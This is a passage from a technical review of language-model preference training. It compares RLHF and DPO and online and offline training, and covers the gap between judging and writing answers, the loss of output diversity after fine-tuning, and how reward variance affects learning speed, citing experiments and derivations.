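$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

Because the sum covers every way of finishing the answer, a simple reward r can lead to a complicated Q. The policy's word probabilities come directly from Q, so DPO has to learn this more complicated function from the comparisons. RLHF learns r from the comparisons and then computes a good policy for it, which takes processing but no further human data.

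Easier judging helps only if training can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network can represent both. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that neural networks behave this way. Fitting a reward model then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. The advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy completely.

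As evidence that summaries are easy to judge, the team reports that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. Larger reward models did no better. This suggests that a small model can judge summaries well, but it doesn't show how large a model must be to write them well.

### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

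If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries. Choosing so few words takes little planning, and the best answer can be worked out from the reward almost immediately. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by about 1% at most.

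The other task kept full-length summaries but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. To judge by this standard, a model would need to know the reference for each post, and it could then simply copy it. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

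The drop from 10–12 points to 1% looks larger than it is, because the figures come from different comparisons. The 10–12 points compare online training from the SFT model with offline DPO, while the 1% measures the effect of an extra online round after offline DPO. That extra round helped with full-length summaries, so the advantage did shrink, but the two figures don't show by how much.

Both tests also changed more than the gap. Shortening the summaries reduced the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ twenty-word sequences but only 10⁸ two-word ones. A fixed set of comparisons can cover much more of the smaller space, which might help offline training regardless of how easy the answers are to judge. Shorter answers also involve fewer dependent choices, which may matter too. GPT-4o also replaced the human labelers, but this is unlikely to explain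 the result, because online training still helped with full-length summaries when GPT-4o supplied the labels.

Scoring with ROUGE-L reduces the number of good answers, since only summaries worded like the reference score well. It also makes accurate reward modeling almost impossible, because the reward model has to predict the reference's wording from the post alone. Online training would fail with such an inaccurate reward model whether or not judging and writing were equally difficult. The two results fit the proposed explanation, but they can't separate the effect of the gap in difficulty between judging and writing from the effects of answer length, the number of good answers, or the quality of the reward model.

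### Ranking well without writing well

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. A DPO-trained policy can serve as an implicit reward model by scoring answers with β log(π/π_ref), but it often ranks them less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them, so a need to learn both does not explain its lower accuracy.

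A model can learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model can rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in seven million attempts.

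The team showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A DPO-style model with 1 billion parameters picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no valid routes itself. An ordinary reward model picked the valid route in 98.0% of pairs.

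Razin and colleagues attribute implicit reward models' weaker ranking elsewhere to a reliance on particular words. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. The ordinary model ranked both the original answers and paraphrases of them perfectly, while the implicit one ranked the originals perfectly but was right on only about 2% of the paraphrases. In tests on real preference data, implicit reward models did worse than ordinary ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code.

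This finding offers another reason why a separate reward model might help in summarization, where good answers can use very different words. But it doesn't refute the idea that writing is harder to learn than judging. A model that recognizes valid routes but can't produce any has clearly learned to rank answers without learning to generate them. Tang and colleagues saw a milder version of this gap, in which offline policies were better than online ones at choosing between two answers but wrote worse answers. The word-based explanation also doesn't obviously predict the two-word result, since Razin and colleagues prove that implicit reward models can fail on unfamiliar words even when answers are one token long.

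### When the reward is simple, and when it is not

A separate reward model helps only if it can represent the reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs best when preference data is unlimited and optimization is perfect.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
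| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The lower left cell, with a simple reward and a complicated policy, is the case Swamy and colleagues describe. But here RLHF can keep its advantage even with unlimited data, because DPO may not find the best policy that the network can express. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory. RLHF did better when it had an accurate reward model and the policy's training was restricted, and DPO did better when the reward model was weaker than the policy.

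Shi and colleagues study the effect of limited data using a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. The error in a learned reward can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only as d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to look for a few important features, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't use one. In their experiments, though, ordinary reward models also ranked answers better than DPO when training data was scarce.

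Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPO only partly fits this pattern. PPO's advantage was largest in coding and absent in factual knowledge, as one would expect if programs are easier to judge than to write and facts are not. But PPO also had no advantage in instruction following, although checking whether an answer has three paragraphs is surely no harder than writing them.

### When online training brings new information

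The puzzle doesn't arise in many comparisons of online and offline training, because the online method receives new judgements. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO in which each round collects fresh preference labels on the current policy's answers. As the policy improves, its answers come closer to the best ones, so the next set of labels is more informative. In their model, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε). For a learner restricted to the original policy's answers, it can grow with 1/ε². At an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

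Online DPO on Apertus 8B belongs in this category too, because a judge model labeled the new answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where regularly collecting new pairs from the updated model gave much stronger results than ordinary DPO. These results support online training, but they don't show that it works because judging an answer is easier than producing it.

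The benefit of online training also depends on the starting model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that sampling from the current policy helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model already produced them often, offline methods could do well. A task whose answers are much easier to judge than to produce can therefore still gain little from online training.

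Larger models may also need online reinforcement learning less. *Aletheia* (2026) tested how well models trained to judge code picked the best of several programs. Online reinforcement learning beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 6.7 at 14 billion. The smallest offline model often produced degenerate text or unreadable verdicts and did worse than random choice, so part of its deficit came from failing to give a usable answer.

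### Which tasks and models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap between judging and producing answers in several families of base models (models without instruction tuning). For each question, the model wrote 128 answers and judged them, for example by reasoning in writing and then scoring each from 1 to 10. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

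The smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. In at least one exception, Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained 3.4 points when the team kept the answers to which it gave the highest probability of being correct. A small model may therefore be able to judge answers to some extent, even if its written assessments don't show it.

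On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point at every size of Qwen-2, although accuracy rose to 41% in the largest model. The result was more surprising for Sudoku, where Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 puzzles that can be checked just by looking for repeated numbers.

| Qwen-2 model | Puzzles solved | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
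| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Only the largest model could use the easier check. Judging an answer can be much easier than producing it in principle but no easier for a particular model, because even a simple check takes some skill. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that most studies find verification easier than generation, but it cites one in which language models were better at writing tests for programs than at recognizing which tests were correct.

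In another experiment, Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately. A stronger judge increased the gap, and a stronger writer reduced it, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap also shrinks with training. When models repeatedly filtered their own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the ones they kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

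### Facts that a model recognizes but cannot recall

The near-zero result for factual questions depends on how well the model has learned the facts. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the answer, confirm a correct answer and reject a wrong one.

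Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. With too little exposure, models could do neither. With more, they could recognize an answer but not yet produce it, and with enough, most could do both. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show when the gap between verifying and producing opened or closed.

Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because models lost the ability to produce the original answers much faster than the ability to recognize them. Models trained on a changed fact began to produce the new answer but kept confirming the old one as well. If a developer used such a model as a judge in preference training, it could reward outdated answers.

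Commercial models showed similar patterns with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. The 34-point difference exaggerates the gap, because guessing would answer half of the yes-or-no questions correctly but almost never produce the right score. The smaller models in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families had wider gaps on factual questions than the larger ones, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found in mathematics.

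The two studies also tested different kinds of judgement. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to be judged. A model may be most likely to accept mistakes that it made itself. Natural Questions may also mix facts that a model has learned well with facts that were rare in its training data, leaving few in between.

Either way, preference training should do little for facts the model has never learned, which fits the flat exam scores in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. It might still help with facts the model recognizes but rarely produces. That could explain the Olmo 3 models' temporary gain in factual recall, though nobody has tested this.

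### Fiction, where models can judge more than they can write

Fiction provides the clearest evidence that models can judge aesthetic quality better than they can produce it, a gap that training can use. Before any training, *Rubric Curriculum RL* had Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to the model's single attempts more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

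The method turns these choices into a reward. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the policy's stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character, and each story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Every 100 steps the team adds a criterion, which receives half the total weight. This keeps the policy from overfitting to one criterion. In a test with a single criterion, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

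Pairwise judgement accounted for most of the gain. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting version, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| How the judge scores stories | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Each story separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| In pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

On HealthBench, pairwise judging added much less, increasing the improvement by only 1.2 percentage points when criteria were added gradually. The team suggests that a model can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but judges a plot more reliably when comparing it with another plot. The gap between judging and producing an answer therefore depends partly on how the judge is asked.

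Larger models gained more from training. The win rate against the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Other factors also matter, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.4%. Each model also served as its own judge, so the trend could reflect better judging, a greater ability to learn from the judgements, or both. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model won 40% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12%. Human readers confirmed the improvement only at 4 billion parameters, and the evidence for the trend with size comes from a language model's judgements of stories.

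## How many good answers a task allows

The fiction model trained in *Rubric Curriculum RL* won most comparisons with its starting version. Each comparison was between two single stories, so the win rate would be just as high if the trained model wrote nearly the same story every time. That repetition would be a problem for a reader who asks for five stories and wants them to differ, but it would not matter in long division, where each problem has one correct answer.

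Researchers use "entropy" for both the spread of good answers a task allows and the spread of answers a model gives, good or bad. A model that tells everyone the same joke has lower entropy than the task, and a model that gives five different results for one division problem has higher entropy than the task.

### Measuring each kind of spread

For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

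$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log n when n answers are equally likely, so exp(H) works as an effective number of answers. Nobody can list every text a language model might write, so researchers use substitutes:

- Token entropy is the entropy of the model's choice of next token, averaged over the positions in its answers. It is cheap to compute, but it is also high when a model varies only its wording.
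- Embedding distance compares meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors. It is near 0 for paraphrases and near 1 for unrelated texts.
- The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct answers in a sample of K. It takes the K × K matrix of similarities between answers, divides it by K, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ) from the eigenvalues λ. Sixteen paraphrases score close to 1, sixteen unrelated answers score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated answers score 2.

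These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by the final Think model. The Think model's stories were more varied in wording (a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in content (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

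What counts as a different answer also depends on the task. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates variety of wording from variety of approach in mathematical solutions. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes a definition of variety for each category of task and treats sameness as a fault only in categories where people want variety.

Measuring the entropy of a task requires a sample of good answers from a source other than the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) used answers from people. It measured the collision probability C = Σ pᵢ², the chance that two independent answers match, and 1/C gives another effective number of answers. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three survey options, C is 0.38 and the effective number is 2.6. A model that splits 90%, 5% and 5% has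 an effective number of 1.2.

On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group did. The fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, where accepted human submissions served as the good answers, two of the models wrote programs that were more alike than the human ones, and the other two wrote programs that were less alike. A low score on a diversity measure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the good answers are.

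### Why preference training narrows a model's answers

Suppose that two answers, A and B, are both good, and that a share p of people prefer A. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what RLHF and DPO do with this disagreement. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for right and wrong answers, and the optimum is

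$$\pi^*(A) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

and the probability of B has 1 − p in place of p. Training raises people's preferences to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1, then the odds of A are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives A 98% of the time.

| People who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
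|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, a preference that a survey could barely detect is enough to remove B almost entirely. The same happens if people are evenly split but the reward model mistakenly scores A 0.04 points higher. These figures describe the optimum, and real training runs often stop before reaching it.

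The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. It equals a cross-entropy term, which is large when the policy gives answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, minus the policy's own entropy. The coefficient β weights both terms, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety.

Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two terms separate weights. With α as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on cross-entropy, the optimum is

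$$\pi^*(A) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

In the 60% example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of A from 98% to 88%, and α = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. Raising α flattens the model's probabilities much as raising the sampling temperature does, but it acts on whole answers rather than on each token. Raising the ordinary temperature above 1 soon produces non-words. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave more varied chat answers for a given loss of quality. The best values of α lay between β and 1, because quality suffered when α was too high.

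The labels can add to the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which annotators tended to choose the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. A reward model that reproduces those choices perfectly will favour conventional answers, and training will then amplify that preference.

Some remedies change the labels instead. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that record equally good answers as ties, so that labelers don't have to pick an arbitrary winner. Another method takes variety into account when selecting the preferred answers.

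### When narrowing helps and when it does harm

When a task has one right answer, developers usually want fine-tuning to narrow the range of answers a model gives. The same narrowing allowed a model trained on evaluators who were right 70% of the time to be right almost always. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, sharpening the majority preference reduces the error, as taking a vote would.

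On contested questions, by contrast, holding a minority view is not a mistake. One hypothetical example concerns the best way to reduce income inequality, with people's views split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over four policies. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and β is 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to name each policy ends up naming the most popular one more than 99.9% of the time.

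Preference-based fine-tuning can make repeated sampling less effective even when a program can check the answer. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, and that one hard problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that uses coordinates in 40% of its attempts has a 98% chance of trying them at least once in eight attempts. After training at β = 0.1, the model uses coordinates in only 1.7% of its attempts, and that chance falls to 13%. In the team's experiments on difficult mathematics problems, models trained with the extra entropy weight solved more when they had many attempts.

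Verifiable rewards have the same problem. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1, a model that can solve a task in only one way gets the same reward as a model that can solve it in five. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) summarizes several studies in which reinforcement learning on such rewards raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

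### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of Olmo 3's answers at every stage of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each version gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The team removed the Think models' reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so the results cover only final answers.

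The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

| Model and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, one-sentence news summaries | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18% |
| Instruct, predicting what code does | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26% |
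| Instruct, school mathematics | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |
| Instruct, fiction | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Instruct, contested values (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

In both series, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than preference training did. The derivation above therefore accounts for only part of the loss, and for very little of it in the Think models.

The training data best explains the timing. The Think model's SFT examples, about 2.3 million reasoning traces, came from only two other models, and SFT left it with 38% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct series started from the Think SFT model and trained on examples from more sources, and its diversity rose to 62% of the base model's. DPO then removed more than a third of the remaining diversity in the Instruct model, compared with about a tenth in the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's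 answers are already alike, the chosen and rejected answers are alike too, so DPO changes little.

This comparison used existing models, so the data was not the only thing that varied. The two sets of SFT examples also differed in format, since the Instruct data contained no reasoning traces. Skobelev and colleagues did vary the amount of data when they fine-tuned their four models on people's survey answers. For every model and survey, the typical collision rate came within 10% of the human rate after about 3,000 examples. The model that had started closest to the human rate became much too uniform after a small amount of data, and recovered only with more. On the programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions made the uniform models more varied and the scattered models less so.

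Asking the Think models to answer without reasoning did not restore the lost diversity, and it lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 18%. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model and 80% for Instruct.

### How much of the loss is wrong answers disappearing

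A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, but this loss of diversity is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues estimated its size on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. Any loss that remains among the correct answers means the model is giving a narrower range of good answers.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the average embedding distance was 0.41 among all the base model's programs but only 0.12 among its correct ones. Both figures were 0.09 for the finished Instruct model, so nearly all the variety lost in training had come from wrong programs.

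Karouzos and colleagues estimate that genuine narrowing accounts for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on exact instruction following. For MBPP, which, like HumanEval, consists of short programs, they report 38% in the text, but their published diversity scores for the finished models imply 62% to 65%. All these shares are rough because the calculation leaves out prompts on which a model gave fewer than two correct answers, so the base model's figures come from the prompts that were easiest for it.

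Majority voting shows the effect of narrowing. On school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's by only 0.4 points because it was already right 93% of the time. Both models found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 95% of the problems, so training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

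DPO had a similar effect on the Instruct model's programs. On HumanEval, the model's success rate rose from 63% to 73% with one attempt, but by less than one point with 16 attempts. On free-text TruthfulQA, the share of questions that the Think model got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 21.5% to 13.8% after DPO. Reinforcement learning later recovered most of that loss. The Think model's AIME results showed that DPO does not always reduce the share of questions a model can get right at least once in many attempts.

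### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Fiction has no answer key, so variety among good stories is at stake. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare each model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Wins against the base model | Effective number of stories in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 |
| Instruct after SFT | 93.1% | 3.2 |
| Instruct after DPO | 96.9% | 2.8 |
| Instruct, finished | 97.3% | 2.6 |
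| Think after SFT | 96.8% | 2.9 |
| Think after DPO | 98.0% | 2.6 |
| Think, finished | 97.3% | 2.6 |

Both finished models won over 97% of comparisons, but their 16 stories were as varied as 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9. Most of the change in win rate and variety happened during SFT. DPO then added 1 to 4 points to the win rate and removed about a tenth of the remaining variety.

Beating a base model is also a low bar, since a base model has had no training in following instructions. The win rate could not measure the loss of variety because the judge never saw two stories by the same model together. Training on fiction succeeded by the definition used so far, average true quality per answer, but a publisher who commissioned 16 stories from the model might be dissatisfied with how similar they were.

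On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both series. Embeddings can show that the answers have become alike, but not which viewpoints have disappeared. In a separate test for contradictions, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of opinions or inconsistency.

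### When every answer scores the same

Too little variety can also stop a model from learning. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those below it. If r̄ is the average score for a prompt, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

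When all the answers score the same, every term is zero. When they score nearly the same, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the update:

$$\big\lVert \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] \big\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\lVert\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\rVert^2}$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses this argument to design a loss that spreads scores apart. The quantity under the first root is the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

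*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem persists as training continues. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so updates that start small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten, other things being equal. The result applies to true quality as well as to the training reward.

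An accurate reward model can still have low reward variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a policy gives four ordinary answers equally often and almost never gives a fifth, abusive one. One reward model scores the abusive answer 0 and the others 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, which ranks all five correctly. A second model scores the same answers, in the same order, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 1, which ranks one of the ten pairs incorrectly. The second model is less accurate, but its reward variance is about 840 times as high. Stretching the first model's scores would not help if the range is fixed, because they already run from 0 to 1.

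Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, and some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers but similar scores to another's. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer.

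### Testing reward models as teachers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself and taking the rest from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. The team put all the rewards on a common scale.

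| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's answers at −0.28. The squeezed model, built to be accurate but unhelpful, accounts for much of that negative correlation. An average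 of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

High reward variance is also not enough without accuracy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but true quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. In longer runs, imperfect reward models also reached their ceiling sooner, and true quality sometimes fell afterwards, as in the overoptimization experiments. Reward variance mainly affects how fast a policy changes, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve it. Best-of-n sampling makes no gradual updates, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however close together the model's scores are.

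A small study with verifiable rewards may be an example of a model running out of differences to learn from. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in simulated AI training jobs. SFT raised its score on hard tasks from 0.31 to 0.83. Sixty steps of GRPO then added 0.2 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, three sampled answers earned identical scores because the model made the same mistake each time.

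Sagtani and Garg offer this as a hypothesis, and their own control experiment suggests it isn't the whole explanation. GRPO starting from the original model had far more room for improvement but gained only 1.6 points on the same tasks. The short run and small learning rate may have limited both results.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

DPO has a counterpart to reward variance. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample pairs of answers to a prompt, compute the probability that each answer beats the other, and take the variance:

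$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

A prompt's preference variance is 0 when every comparison between its responses is a toss-up, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 when nearly every comparison has a clear winner. The size of the prompt's DPO update is provably at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces near-identical answers, so the model has little to learn from comparing them. A request for help with hacking may produce both refusals and instructions, which gives a strong training signal.

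A developer can therefore estimate which prompts are worth labeling. Guo and colleagues generated five answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO separately on the half with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. With two starting models and two datasets, the high-variance half always gave the best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. It beat the low-variance half by 1.1 to 4.3 points and the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

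Guo and colleagues then kept only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, with the dataset's original labels. The resulting model won 34.3% of comparisons, compared with 32.5% after training on all the prompts and 24.8% before DPO. They describe these labels as human, but a language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, so the result provides little direct evidence about reducing human effort.

Several of these differences could be due to chance, because AlpacaEval scores vary between repeated runs. The consistent direction of the differences across models and datasets is better evidence than any single figure. The 10% result also suggests that the other 90% of the prompts contributed very little.

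Preference variance depends on the reward model used to estimate it. A prompt can have low variance because its answers are equally good or because the reward model fails to distinguish between them. Dropping low-variance prompts could therefore remove subtle cases that would be useful for training if a better judge scored them.

### What entropy predicts

If a model's entropy predicted success, a developer could monitor training without measuring quality. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The table shows the rank correlation between token entropy and two measures of performance.

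| Benchmark | Average accuracy over 64 attempts | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval | 0.63 | −0.32 |

The correlation with average accuracy is strongly negative on contest programming, weak on most of the mathematics, and clearly positive on exact instruction following. Higher entropy went with solving more mathematics problems at least once, which fits the geometry example, but the relationship was moderate at best.

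Performance can also improve without a loss of entropy. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to rise and finished higher than in the run without the bonus. They also found that less varied training problems made entropy fall further, so training data affects entropy in reinforcement learning too. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for preference training.

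The number of good answers a task allows is no better at separating successes from failures. Obscure factual questions and competition mathematics problems both have one right answer, but DPO raised mathematics scores far more than factual scores in most of the recent open models that answer without a long reasoning trace. Chat and fiction allow many good answers, and they improved as well. The number of good answers does predict how much is lost when fine-tuning narrows the range of a model's answers. Almost nothing is lost on a sum, some solutions are missed on a hard problem that allows several attempts, and a good part of the value is lost in fiction or on contested questions.

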